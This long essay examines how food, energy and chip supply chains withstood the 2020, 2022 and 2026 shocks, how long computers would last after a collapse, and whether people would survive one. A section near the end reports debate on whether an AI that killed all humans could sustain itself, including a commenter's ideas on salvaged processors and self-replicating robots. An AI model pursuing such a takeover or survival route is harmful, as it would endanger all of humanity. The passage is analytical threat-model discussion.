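In spring 2020, infections among workers closed so many American slaughterhouses that meat processing briefly fell by about 40 per cent. Farmers killed pigs they could not sell while shops ran short of pork. Most plants reopened within weeks, and the world's cereal harvest that year was a record. Yet the number of hungry people rose by more than 100 million between 2019 and 2021, according to UN agencies, largely because many people had lost income.

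German industrialists warned that losing Russian gas would be an economic disaster. When Russia cut off most of its gas to Europe in 2022, German households and firms reduced their consumption by about a fifth, chemical companies imported ammonia instead of making it, and the economy had a mild downturn. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann concluded in 2023 that firms had found substitutes much more easily than the industrialists expected. Some of the gas that replaced Russia's would otherwise have gone to poorer countries. Pakistan asked for offers of liquefied gas in July 2022, received none and rationed electricity.

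The 2026 shock was larger. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which then blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. According to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Lessons on Energy Security after the Hormuz Crisis*, the blockade disrupted about 18.4 million barrels of oil a day, roughly a fifth of world supply. Immediate adjustments reduced the shortfall to around 11 million barrels a day. The International Energy Agency reports that about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas had also passed through the strait.

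In April, Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency, said the world was losing about 13 million barrels of oil a day, compared with 5 million in each of the oil crises of the 1970s (Fortune, 2026). The world now uses almost twice as much oil as it did then, so the loss was about 12 per cent of consumption, against 8 or 9 per cent in the earlier crises.

Governments released emergency stocks on a record scale, companies drew down their own, and exporters found other routes. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) put the fall in demand at 4.9 million barrels a day in the second quarter and 2.8 million in the third. But by late summer diesel, jet fuel and petrol were in short supply, Hydrocarbon Engineering reported. In November the IEA said that consumers were increasingly absorbing the shock through high prices because other buffers were running down, according to Hürriyet Daily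 News' *Mideast crisis ‘largest threat’ to energy security ever*. The closure also caused a shortage of helium, which chip factories need.

Fertiliser had fewer buffers. About a third of the world's seaborne fertiliser had passed through the strait, and the price of urea roughly doubled within weeks, according to the Food Security Portal, a website of the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). The price eased in May, when China said it would lift its ban on urea exports and the northern planting season ended. IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) reports that nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels by September, although the strait was still closed.

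Phosphate fertiliser was harder to replace. Making it requires sulphur, and according to IFPRI, 40 to 45 per cent of the world's sulphur exports normally come from the region. Few people outside the industry had discussed this chokepoint. Some governments made the shortage worse for other countries. Export bans keep fertiliser cheap at home but take it off the world market, and subsidies allow a country's farmers to outbid those elsewhere.

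Even so, there was no worldwide shortage of grain in 2026. On 4 December FAO forecast a cereal harvest of 3 billion tonnes, only 1.7 per cent below the previous year's. Its food price index stood at 132, up 5.4 per cent in a year but well below the peak of about 160 in March 2022. FAO (2026) also expected cereal stocks to grow by 1.8 per cent, but much of the increase was wheat that Russia and Ukraine could not ship.

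Some countries also fared worse than the averages show. Jorge Moreira da Silva, who leads the UN's effort to get fertiliser through the Strait of Hormuz, said in November that food prices had doubled in Sudan in six months and that farmers in Nepal could no longer afford fertiliser. Gulf News' *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports his warning that 45 million people could face severe hunger if farmers kept missing planting seasons. The warning was conditional, and he was pressing the US and Iran for a deal. But fertiliser affects food supplies only at the next harvest, and many farmers had bought theirs before the war, so the 2027 harvests will be a better test. FAO already expects South African farmers to plant about 10 per cent less maize, partly because of higher costs.

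### Can people fall back on farming?

Most subjects of Rome and the Maya kings could feed themselves, but few people in rich countries could do so today. Only about 3% of workers in those countries farm, so a collapse that stopped food deliveries to cities would probably kill a larger share of the population than most ancient collapses did.

People would need land, seed, tools and animals as well as farming skills. American farmers harvest roughly 130 million hectares of crops. Moersdorf and colleagues assume one draught animal for every five hectares, so working that land would require about 26 million cattle. The United States has more than 80 million cattle, but hardly any have pulled a plough, and training them would take longer than city dwellers could wait for food.

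Cuba shows that a slower adjustment is possible. It lost most of its imported fuel and fertiliser when the Soviet Union broke up. Farmers went back to oxen, people planted vegetables in the cities, and adults lost about 5 kilograms on average, but there was no mass famine. Cuba still had a government that rationed food, and the country could still import some.

The opposing argument is that wealth, stockpiles, science and trade make a collapse much less likely to begin. Famines kill far fewer people now than a century ago, although the world's population is about four times as large. The shocks of 2020, 2022 and 2026 support this argument, since none came close to causing a collapse in a country at peace. They also undermine the strongest version of the network fragility argument, which holds that losing one important link brings down everything connected to it.

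Both arguments can be right, because one is about how often disasters happen and the other is about how severe they are. Suppose a farming society has a 10 per cent chance each century of losing a third of its people to hunger, and an industrial society has a 1 per cent chance of losing two-thirds. The farming society loses an average of 3.3 per cent of its people a century and the industrial society 0.7 per cent, even though a disaster in the industrial society would kill twice the share of its people.

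Wealth may nevertheless help less in a global disaster than it has in recent crises. In 2022, rich countries secured gas by outbidding poorer ones, which did not add to the world's supply. This would not work in a disaster that left no country with anything to sell.

Which countries are most at risk therefore depends on the kind of shock. When prices rise but markets still work, people in Sudan or Nepal go hungry long before people in Chicago do. If power grids failed everywhere and stayed down, a Nepali village that grows its own rice might well fare better than Chicago.

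## What computing needs from farms, power grids and chip factories

Unlike a village that grows its own rice, a city can't manage without computers, because the companies that supply its power, food and money use them to do it. The chips in those computers come from one of the longest supply chains in industry, which depends on farms and power grids. If the chain broke, existing computers would run for a while, but nobody could replace them as they wore out.

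### From quartz to data centre

A chip is a small piece of silicon that can hold billions of tiny switches called transistors. Producers make the silicon from quartz, which is abundant. They heat the quartz with carbon in electric furnaces, purify the resulting silicon chemically, melt it at more than 1,400°C and slowly pull out a single large crystal. Then they saw the crystal into wafers less than a millimetre thick.

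Molten silicon picks up impurities from almost anything it touches, so producers melt it in crucibles of exceptionally pure quartz. Most of this quartz comes from two companies' mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded the town and stopped both companies. They restarted within weeks, and existing stocks covered the gap. Producers can also purify quartz from other deposits or make it synthetically, at a higher cost. Chipmaking relies heavily on Spruce Pine but could probably continue without it.

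The wafers go to a fab, where lithography machines print the circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these extreme ultraviolet machines. Each has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML delivers about fifty machines a year. ASML and its suppliers took roughly two decades to turn the idea into a reliable product. If a disaster destroyed ASML's factory and killed its engineers, fabs could use their existing machines until the spare parts ran out. After that they would have to use older types of lithography machine, which the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also make, and produce slower or less efficient chips.

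After each printing step, reactive gases etch away the exposed material, and other machines add new layers. A wafer spends about three months going through more than a thousand such steps. In the early 2020s, Taiwan made roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. With experienced staff and a full range of suppliers, TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, began building its first Arizona chip factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

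Replacing all of Taiwan's fabs would take longer, because everyone would order the same equipment at once. If the lost fabs had contained 150 extreme ultraviolet machines, ASML would need three years to replace them even if it sold to nobody else.

Other factories then cut the wafers into chips and package them, which means connecting them to memory and a circuit board. AI chips sit beside stacks of fast memory that only three companies make in large volumes. The insulating film in most high-end packages comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company. Finally, the data centre needs transformers, cooling equipment and a connection to the grid.

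| Step | Main inputs | Chokepoint | Rough time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Quartz, carbon, electricity | Crucible quartz from Spruce Pine | Months to a few years |
| Lithography | Lasers, mirrors, light-sensitive coatings | ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines | Ten years or more |
| Etching and layering | Speciality gases, pure water, steady power | Taiwan's advanced fabs | Three to ten years |
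| Packaging | Memory, insulating film | Three memory makers, one film maker | One to three years |
| Data centre | Chips, transformers, power | Large transformers, grid connections | One to several years |

These times are rough estimates that assume the rest of the world's industry is still working. The writer Gwern points out that chipmakers made their progress during 60 years without a major war in Japan, Taiwan or the United States. The industry's ability to survive a nuclear war has never been tested.

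### Workers who don't grow food

Engineers can spend ten years learning to run a chip factory only if other people feed them. Suppose a region has 100 million workers, and 10 million of them make its chips, computers and electricity or supply those industries. If 3 per cent of all workers farm, those 10 million are about a tenth of the workers who don't. If 80 per cent had to farm, as in many pre-industrial societies, they would be half, and the other half would have to do all the building, weaving, teaching, nursing and governing.

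Even rich countries with working universities struggle to find enough of these specialists. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* reports an estimate that American chipmakers will need nearly 189,000 more workers by the end of the decade and may fail to fill as many as 157,000 of those jobs. Data centres need electricians and builders too. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that skilled workers must put in about 5 person-years for each megawatt of new data centre and 6 for each megawatt of new generating capacity. A 1,000-megawatt data centre and matching power stations would therefore take about 11,000 person-years to build, including about 1.8 million hours of electricians' work on the data centre alone.

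Much of what chip engineers know is not in any manual. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. This is an intuition, and Lee says he doesn't know enough about the industry to have a strong view. But a famine could have a similar effect without killing any engineers. If a chip factory's staff left to work on farms for ten years, their skills would fade, and they would have trained no successors.

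### Fabs need the grid, and the grid needs chips

A chip factory, or fab, stops almost as soon as it loses power. In June 2019 a 13-minute power cut hit a large memory factory at Yokkaichi in Japan, and production did not return to normal until mid-July. Samsung's fab in Austin lost power during the Texas freeze of February 2021 and took more than a month to recover. A sudden stop can ruin partly processed wafers, and engineers have to clean, check and recalibrate the equipment before restarting.

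Power grids, farms and ports also depend on chips, but a halt in chip production would affect them much more slowly. There are chips in grid control rooms, in the relays that disconnect faulty lines, in tractors and in port cranes, and these keep working after the factory that made them closes. During the chip shortage of 2021, carmakers built roughly 10 million fewer vehicles than planned and farmers waited months for new tractors, but the shortage caused no blackouts or failed harvests.

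Suppose a grid has 100,000 electronic controllers, 5 per cent of them fail each year, and its operators keep two years' worth of spares. If chipmaking stops everywhere, the spares cover the failures for the first two years. By the end of the fifth year, about 14 per cent of the controllers have failed and have no replacement. Engineers would have had five years to salvage parts, bypass the less important controllers or restart a fab. An older fab would be enough, since most industrial controllers use older kinds of chip that fabs in many countries can make.

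A long worldwide blackout would be far more dangerous, because it would stop all the fabs at once and the grid's own electronics might need replacing at the same time. Engineers would have only existing chips with which to restart enough of the grid to run a fab. Their success would depend on spares, salvage and how much equipment had survived, and nobody has tried this on anything like that scale.

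### The helium shortage of 2026

The war with Iran disrupted the supply of helium, which chipmakers cannot do without. Helium is mostly a by-product of natural gas. Qatar supplied about 30 per cent of the world's helium until Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and Iranian strikes also damaged Qatari infrastructure. Chip factories use helium to carry heat away from wafers during etching. It also cools extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, according to Zafar (2026) in *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*. Companies can't stockpile liquid helium for years because it slowly boils away, even in insulated tanks.

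Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because its companies had become much more dependent on Qatar in the years before Qatari supply failed. Qatar provided nearly 88 per cent of Taiwan's imports of helium and other rare gases in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

Russia then restricted helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risks to ease quickly. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases, announced price increases averaging more than 30 per cent from July (DIGITIMES, *China moves to build helium reserve*, 2026).

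Helium buyers turned to the United States, the world's largest producer. By mid-July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were importing more helium and other noble gases from there than from any other country (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). At the end of the month, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that chipmakers in all three countries had so far avoided broad disruptions to production.

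As of November, the chemist Sophia Hayes had heard of no company closing a plant, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Polar Semiconductor, which has a fab in Minnesota, bought helium from three suppliers, only one of which had restricted deliveries. Near the start of the war, the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix had said that its stocks and varied suppliers left "almost no chance" of harm. Later reports fit that prediction, though the company had good reason to reassure its customers.

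It is less clear how much recycling helped. Hayes said that manufacturers can redesign equipment to use less helium and hospitals can have MRI scanners altered to recycle it. Such changes take time, and Marketplace gives no figure for the helium that fabs recovered. Higher prices, new suppliers and existing stocks probably helped more in the first months.

Chipmakers could also outbid other buyers. If they normally use a quarter of the world's helium and 30 per cent of the supply disappears, the remaining 70 per cent is still nearly three times what they need. Helium is a small part of the cost of a chip, so chipmakers can pay prices at which party balloon sellers would stop buying it. They therefore don't need a substitute for helium as long as other buyers can do without it.

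The industry was strained but kept producing chips, even though demand was growing quickly. This is evidence that production can continue after the loss of a large share of one essential material. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if chipmakers had less of a material than they need, or lost something that only they use, such as ASML's machines.

The switch to American helium also replaced one dependence with another. Yu (2026) is more worried about this change in *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*. The United States once had a national helium reserve in Texas, but Congress ordered its sale in 2013 and the government completed the sale in 2024. In October 2026 the Department of Energy put helium on its list of critical materials. Audrey Robertson, an official at the department, said helium could be "a single point of failure" (St.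 John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). American officials had earlier dropped helium from a similar list because they thought the domestic supply was secure.

Other shortages were slowing the growth of computing at the same time. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's report on the outlook, delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting faster growth. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now support. The industry faces these limits because it is trying to expand very fast, not because it is about to fail, but they leave memory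 makers and packaging plants with little spare capacity to cover for a competitor that loses a factory.

### How long existing computers would last

If chipmaking stopped everywhere and a constant share *h* of computers failed each year, the share still working after *t* years would be

(1 − *h*)ᵗ.

| Failing each year | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years | Left after 90 years |
|---|---|---|---|
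| 2% | 82% | 55% | 16% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 1% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.01% |

The storage company Backblaze reported that about 1.6 per cent of its hard drives failed in 2024. In an earlier study of large computer systems, Bianca Schroeder and Garth Gibson (2007) found that operators typically replaced 2 to 4 per cent of their drives a year, and up to 13 per cent in some systems. A computer fails more often than any one of its essential parts. If it has five, each with a 1.5 per cent chance of failing in a year, about 7 per cent of such computers will fail each year. An annual failure rate of 5 to 10 per cent is therefore reasonable for ordinary computers.

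The processors that run AI systems work harder and may fail sooner. Meta used 16,384 of them to train its Llama 3 model in 2024, and faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. That is about 9 faults a year for every 100 processors, though a restart could fix some of them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that such processors last about five to seven years. If one in six failed each year, 16 per cent would be left after ten years and 0.4 per cent after thirty. However, data centres often retire working processors because newer ones do more with the same electricity, whereas after a collapse people would keep them for as long as they ran.

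The real decline would probably not be smooth. Batteries and fans wear out, some capacitors dry up, and flash memory can lose its contents after years without power. Schroeder told Popular Science that most of the computer components she examines show signs of ageing. If the failure rate rises with age, the table is too optimistic about the later decades. Survivors might also lack the clean, cool air and steady power of data centres. But they could run a machine for an hour a day and keep others switched off in a dry room, which data centres have no reason to do.

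### Salvage and simpler chips

*Unplanned Obsolescence: Hardware and Software After Collapse* (Jang, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) estimated the lifetimes of computer parts. Discussing the paper in *Technology after Collapse*, Griffiths (2017) notes that most components last less than ten years. But viznut's *Permacomputing Update 2021* reports the paper's conclusion that people might keep some of today's hardware going for several human generations, even if the whole chip industry collapsed at once.

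Both can be right, because the world has so many computers. Suppose there are 2 billion, and 5 per cent of those still working fail each year. Half would fail within 14 years, but about 20 million would still work after 90 years. If the failure rate were 10 per cent, about 150,000 would still work after 90 years. A typical owner would therefore lose their computer fairly soon, but a determined community might be able to find a working one for decades.

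Repair would stretch the supply further. Public Sphere Project observes that microchips can last for decades, but that people often have to throw away a whole device because one small part has failed and they can't replace it. If a thousand identical computers each have four essential parts, and every part has an 80 per cent chance of still working, only about 410 of the computers will work (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If people can swap parts freely, they can build nearly 800 working machines. Swapping is harder in practice because today's computers come in thousands of models, and manufacturers solder or glue many of the parts in place.

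Repair also requires skilled people. Jang and colleagues suggest that networks of repairers could find parts and keep skills alive, and that "semi-ascetic cultural organizations" might look after computers, much as religious groups in China once maintained roads after the government stopped. They recommend setting up ways to communicate and share files before mobile computing breaks down, because the internet would decay too. The undersea cables that carry most international data now have some 150 to 200 faults a year that repair ships must fix. Griffiths suggests shortwave radio as a substitute, since it can carry text across the world with little power, though very slowly. He adds that computers that no longer receive software updates become easier targets for viruses.

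Collapse OS, an operating system by the programmer Virgil Dupras, is meant for use after the last modern computer has stopped working. It runs on the Z80, a processor from 1976, and people can use it to program microcontrollers, the small chips that run equipment such as pumps and motors. Billions of microcontrollers would still be around after a collapse, but programming one usually takes a computer. In the project's *Why?*, Dupras expects a community's last modern computers to fail decades after the supply chain breaks, so he doubts he will live to see his system become useful.

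Dupras chose old chips because they are easier to repair and copy. He does not claim that they last longer. Two broken 1980s game consoles are more likely than two broken laptops to yield one that works. Old chips also often have long metal pins that people can wire by hand, while most modern ones need a custom circuit board. A Z80 has about 9,000 transistors, so a simple new fab might be able to make one long before it could make a modern processor.

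Dupras also expects the global supply chain to collapse before 2030. The industry's response to the helium shortage gives little support to that date, but the design could be useful whenever a collapse happened. He admits that it would help only after a collapse of a particular size, since people would still have modern computers after a mild one and more urgent problems after a very severe one. Boone, in *Is Collapse OS really a practical proposition?*, shares the worry that engineers are losing the skills to work with simple computers, but questions whether the system is practical.

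A Z80 could control an irrigation pump or keep a village's grain accounts, but it could not run anything like today's AI, so preserving simple computing would do almost nothing to preserve AI. Even a small language model with a billion parameters needs about a billion multiplications for each word it produces. The Z80 has no instruction for multiplication and takes roughly 200 steps to do one, at 4 million steps a second, so each word would take about 14 hours. The model would also need some 15,000 times as much memory as the chip can directly use.

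### Could AI systems outlast the people who maintain them?

AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed everyone today to pursue its own goals, as some writers on the dangers of AI imagine, would probably doom itself. Nobody would be left to run the power stations or to replace its processors, which would fail within years. Only a few companies can carry out each step of chipmaking, and much of their knowledge exists only in the minds of their staff.

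AI Impacts argues that even if a very capable AI system worked out how to do all of this by itself, it could not be sure of succeeding unless it practised first, and people would notice it practising how to run fabs and a grid. It might instead persuade or force people to help, but it would need many people in many countries. The whole argument assumes that the system has long-term goals and so needs to survive. But an AI system might destroy its own means of survival, just as people sometimes commit murder-suicide.

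A commenter on the post objected that it doesn't seriously look for solutions from the AI's point of view, and so misses obvious ways to reduce the difficulties. One possibility is to use salvaged hardware. A few AI systems with robots and solar panels would not need a national grid, and people would have left millions of processors behind when they died. If there were 10 million and 10 per cent of those still working failed each year, about 400,000 would be left after thirty years. Salvage could give AI systems decades to rebuild the industry, provided that their first robots could repair themselves and make more robots, which today's robots can't do without people.

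In a January 2026 essay, Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if AI systems and their machines could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human died. They would have to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, put up buildings and power stations, and repair everything that broke. She thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In her view, companies would compete to automate their factories as soon as AI could do the work, so regulation and habit would delay it by no more than a couple of years.

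Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He argues that machines in the physical world take longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he wrote about a small delivery robot that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. Its maker has grown a lot since, but the robots are still far from common.

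Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether AI or hardware is holding humanoid robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks that robot hands are much worse than human ones, and that robots break too often and cost too much to repair. Starting with few robots would matter little if production doubled every year. If companies made 10,000 this year, they would have made about 20 million after ten years, 100 million after about thirteen and a billion after about sixteen. But if each robot wore out within a year, the number in use could never exceed one year's production. Most of the disagreement is therefore about when robots will be good and durable enough for such growth to begin.

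Cotra and Lee also disagree about fab workers' unwritten knowledge. Cotra expects companies to train AI on the workers' tasks because automating them would be profitable, and she thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. This would weaken Lee's argument about restarting the fabs, since an AI system that already ran a fab could still run it if the staff were gone. Lee doubts that automation will reach the last few tasks soon, because it is often cheaper to pair a specialised machine with a person who carries the parts or fixes the jams. Those people have to be where the work is, such as at a particular mine in Chile.

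*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* agrees that AI would first need a robotic industry about as large as the whole world economy, and that fabs would be the main difficulty. It suggests that robots building more robots might achieve this in about a year. That looks far too fast for industry like today's, in which a single fab takes several years to build. Cotra mentions another route, in which very advanced AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves and need no fabs. Lee accepts that a clever enough system might find such a technology, but thinks it could take decades to develop.

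Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to map their jobs and track how the number changes. A collapse that forced most of those people into farming in the next few years would probably end large-scale AI, within days where the power failed and within a decade or two elsewhere.

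## Whether people would survive a global collapse

A family in Malawi that grows maize with a hoe could keep doing so if every chip factory closed. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and humanity would die out only if all their communities died out along with everyone else. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020) is one of the most detailed attempts to judge how likely that is. She assumes that a catastrophe has stopped nearly all the world's critical systems for more than six months, and asks whether everyone left would die within about a generation. She does not estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

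| Killed at once | Survivors | Other damage | Left after famine and fighting (her guess) | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | 10 million to hundreds of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, cooling, perhaps a lingering disease | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

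A commenter on Rodriguez's post puts "very unlikely" at 1 to 10 per cent, and Rodriguez adds another 10 to 20 per cent for the last case. These figures are judgements, and she calls the work a first step. She spent about an hour on some of the most important questions, such as whether natural disasters could wipe out a small population.

### Half the population dead

Rodriguez first considers a pandemic that kills four billion people but leaves roads, power lines and the climate intact, and she doubts that it would cause a global collapse. One commenter is more confident that it would not, arguing that half as many people would need half as much food and could keep the better half of the farmland and oil wells, and that the Black Death did not reduce the food available to each survivor. Another replies that frightened workers would stay at home, which could stop industry even if enough of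 them survived to run it.

If critical systems did fail, people would live on what remained in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez calls this time the grace period, a term she takes from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. A rough formula for food is

grace period = normal months of food in store × share of stocks intact / share of people alive.

If distributed evenly, the world's end-of-season cereal stocks could feed everyone for up to four months, or half the population for up to eight. Rodriguez estimates that stocks would last billions of survivors several months to a year. In a later interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), she said that grain would last only a week or two. That is hard to reconcile with the size of the stocks, though it may be right for countries that hold almost none.

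She expects people to fight over these supplies until only 10 to 100 million are left, who could then live on the remainder for one to ten years. This seems too pessimistic, since the world fed about 800 million people in 1750 without modern industry. But sharing is also dangerous, as a commenter noted, because if 100 people divide food that would keep 50 alive until the harvest, all 100 may starve.

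The survivors would also have to learn to farm, fish or hunt. Rodriguez cites evidence against her own view from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who collected cases of explorers who starved where local people thrived. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic in the 1840s. They did not know how the Inuit find the breathing holes of seals, or how to recognise old sea ice that has lost enough salt to drink when melted. In Australia in 1861, Burke and Wills ate nardoo, a desert plant, without preparing it as local people did, and it slowly depleted their vitamin B1.

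Rodriguez replies that survivors would have books. She checked a popular survival handbook for the techniques the explorers had lacked and found almost all of them, or close substitutes. People would also have knives, lighters, plastic sheets and fishing rods, and many would live near someone who already farmed. She guesses that 5 to 25 per cent of those without experience could feed themselves while they learned.

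The fate of the few explorers who lived supports her point about neighbours. John King, who travelled with Burke and Wills, survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in. Four of the roughly 300 men who landed in Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528 eventually reached Mexico, after years among native people. But a village that can feed one stranger cannot feed a city, so skilled farmers would save some of their neighbours, though probably only a small share of the people who now depend on shops.

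### Nine-tenths dead in a nuclear winter

In the second case, a nuclear war kills nine people in ten and dims the sun. Rodriguez assumes that the war also destroys 55 per cent of stocks, because about that share of the world's people live in nuclear-armed countries or their alliances. By the formula above, the remaining grain would last 4 × 0.45 / 0.1 = 18 months. Rodriguez herself estimates that supplies in general would last from about a year to a decade or more. The cooling could last up to ten years, so many people would need to produce food before it ended.

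She thinks some people could survive, because the cooling would be uneven. In models of a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but 5 to 10°C in the Southern. Farming might still be possible in Australia, New Zealand and perhaps parts of South America and central Africa, and people on many coasts could fish. A commenter pointed out that the crops that could survive a cold spell in the tropics mostly grow far from there, so someone would have to bring the seed.

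Radioactive fallout would kill many people but would not reach everyone. In 1983, researchers estimated that 10,000 megatons of nuclear explosions would leave lethal fallout on about 30 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Rodriguez scales this down to today's arsenals of about 2,500 megatons and gets 7.5 per cent. Some abandoned reactors might also melt down. But Australia has only one reactor, and Chernobyl contaminated an area equal to about 2 per cent of Australia, mostly at levels that were not lethal.

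### One person in ten thousand left

The third case adds biological weapons to the nuclear war and leaves 800,000 people alive. The stored food would be enough to feed them for decades or centuries, so how long it lasts would depend on how soon it spoils. Rodriguez expects supplies to stay usable for at least a decade, which would give people much more time to learn.

The survivors could also be too scattered to find one another. If they lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's 149 million square kilometres of land, each band would have about 1,900 square kilometres to itself, and its nearest neighbours would be roughly 40 kilometres away. Groups of 100 would be about 140 kilometres apart.

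People could walk such distances, and Rodriguez expects them to meet at rivers, along roads and in the cities where they look for supplies. They could also signal with beacons or repaired radios. Her estimate leaves out seas and mountains, and she assumes that people want to meet. Groups might avoid strangers for fear of disease or attack. She replies that thousands of separate groups would be very unlikely to keep avoiding each other for a generation, since larger groups can divide up the work and an infection dies out once it has nobody new to infect.

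Below this level she is much less confident. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damaged infrastructure or a colder climate.

### How few people are enough

The minimum viable population is the smallest group able to reproduce over generations without a high risk of dying out. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes, and she used about 300 in the interview with Wiblin and Harris. The minimum mainly reflects the risk of inbreeding. In a small group, more parents are related to each other, so more children inherit two copies of the same harmful gene.

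Her main example is the Ashkenazi Jews, some 10 million people descended from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several genetic diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly. This shows that a people can flourish despite having few ancestors, but those ancestors lived among millions of other Europeans, so it does not show that 350 people could survive alone.

The Rapanui of Easter Island have grown from 111 people to thousands, but they too had help from ships that brought supplies and from outsiders who married into the community.

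As one commenter noted, biologists usually include disasters and bad luck when they estimate a minimum viable population, which can raise the number considerably. A group of 300 may have enough genetic variety and still be wiped out by a single flood. A group that falls below the minimum can still grow back above it if enough children survive. The range of 100 to 1,000 is therefore a rough guide to genetic safety and does not guarantee survival.

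To show how extreme a catastrophe would have to be, Rodriguez points out that about 800 people would be one ten-millionth of today's population. However, those 800 would need to be within reach of one another.

### The calculation

Rodriguez also works out how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If there are *n* groups, and each independently has a probability *q* of dying out, the probability that all of them die out is

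*q*ⁿ.

Suppose there are 8 million survivors and every group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out.

| Number of groups | People in each | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 800 | 10,000 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% |

Large groups seem to make extinction more likely here only because each has the same 99 per cent chance of dying out as a small one. If a group of a million consisted of ten independent groups of 100,000, its chance of dying out would be 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent. The chance of all eight groups of a million dying out would then return to 45 per cent.

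Rodriguez thinks a 99 per cent chance of dying out is far too high for groups this large. With 800,000 survivors in groups of 10,000, she would put each group's chance of dying out at 90 per cent at most, which makes the chance of human extinction about 1 in 5,000. For groups of 100,000, she would put each group's chance at 80 per cent at most, which makes the chance of human extinction 17 per cent.

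The reassuring results depend on the groups failing independently. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of some worldwide condition, such as a longer winter than anyone expected, that raises every group's chance of dying out to 99.9 per cent. Otherwise the chance is 98.9 per cent, so the average is still 99 per cent. For 800 groups, the probability of extinction is now

0.1 × 0.999⁸⁰⁰ + 0.9 × 0.989⁸⁰⁰ = 4.5 per cent.

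The risk of extinction is then about 1 in 22 instead of 1 in 3,000, although the average group is in no more danger than before. If a shared cause had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be at least 5 per cent no matter how many groups there were.

Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation understates the risk of extinction if groups of survivors tend to fail together. She defends treating their failures as independent, as a fair approximation, because a drought, a polluted well or a cholera outbreak would strike some groups and miss others. This is convincing for local disasters, but a nuclear winter would hurt every group to some degree, and she notes that grief and distrust might make cooperation harder everywhere. The risk of extinction therefore depends less on how often groups fail than on whether anything could harm all of them.

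### Causes that could reach everyone

An ordinary epidemic spreads from person to person, so isolation protects against it. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, a May 2026 post by a biosecurity funder, argues that a disease would probably have to spread through the environment to kill everyone. Its example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria, and in the worst case they would persist in soil and dust and infect anyone who went outside unprotected.

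Even so, the funder now thinks biological threats are unlikely to cause extinction directly, because existing respirators and air filters seem able to protect a household. That protection depends on factories continuing to make filters. After a global collapse, existing stocks of filters, like those of food, would last only for a limited time, and households without electricity could not run powered equipment.

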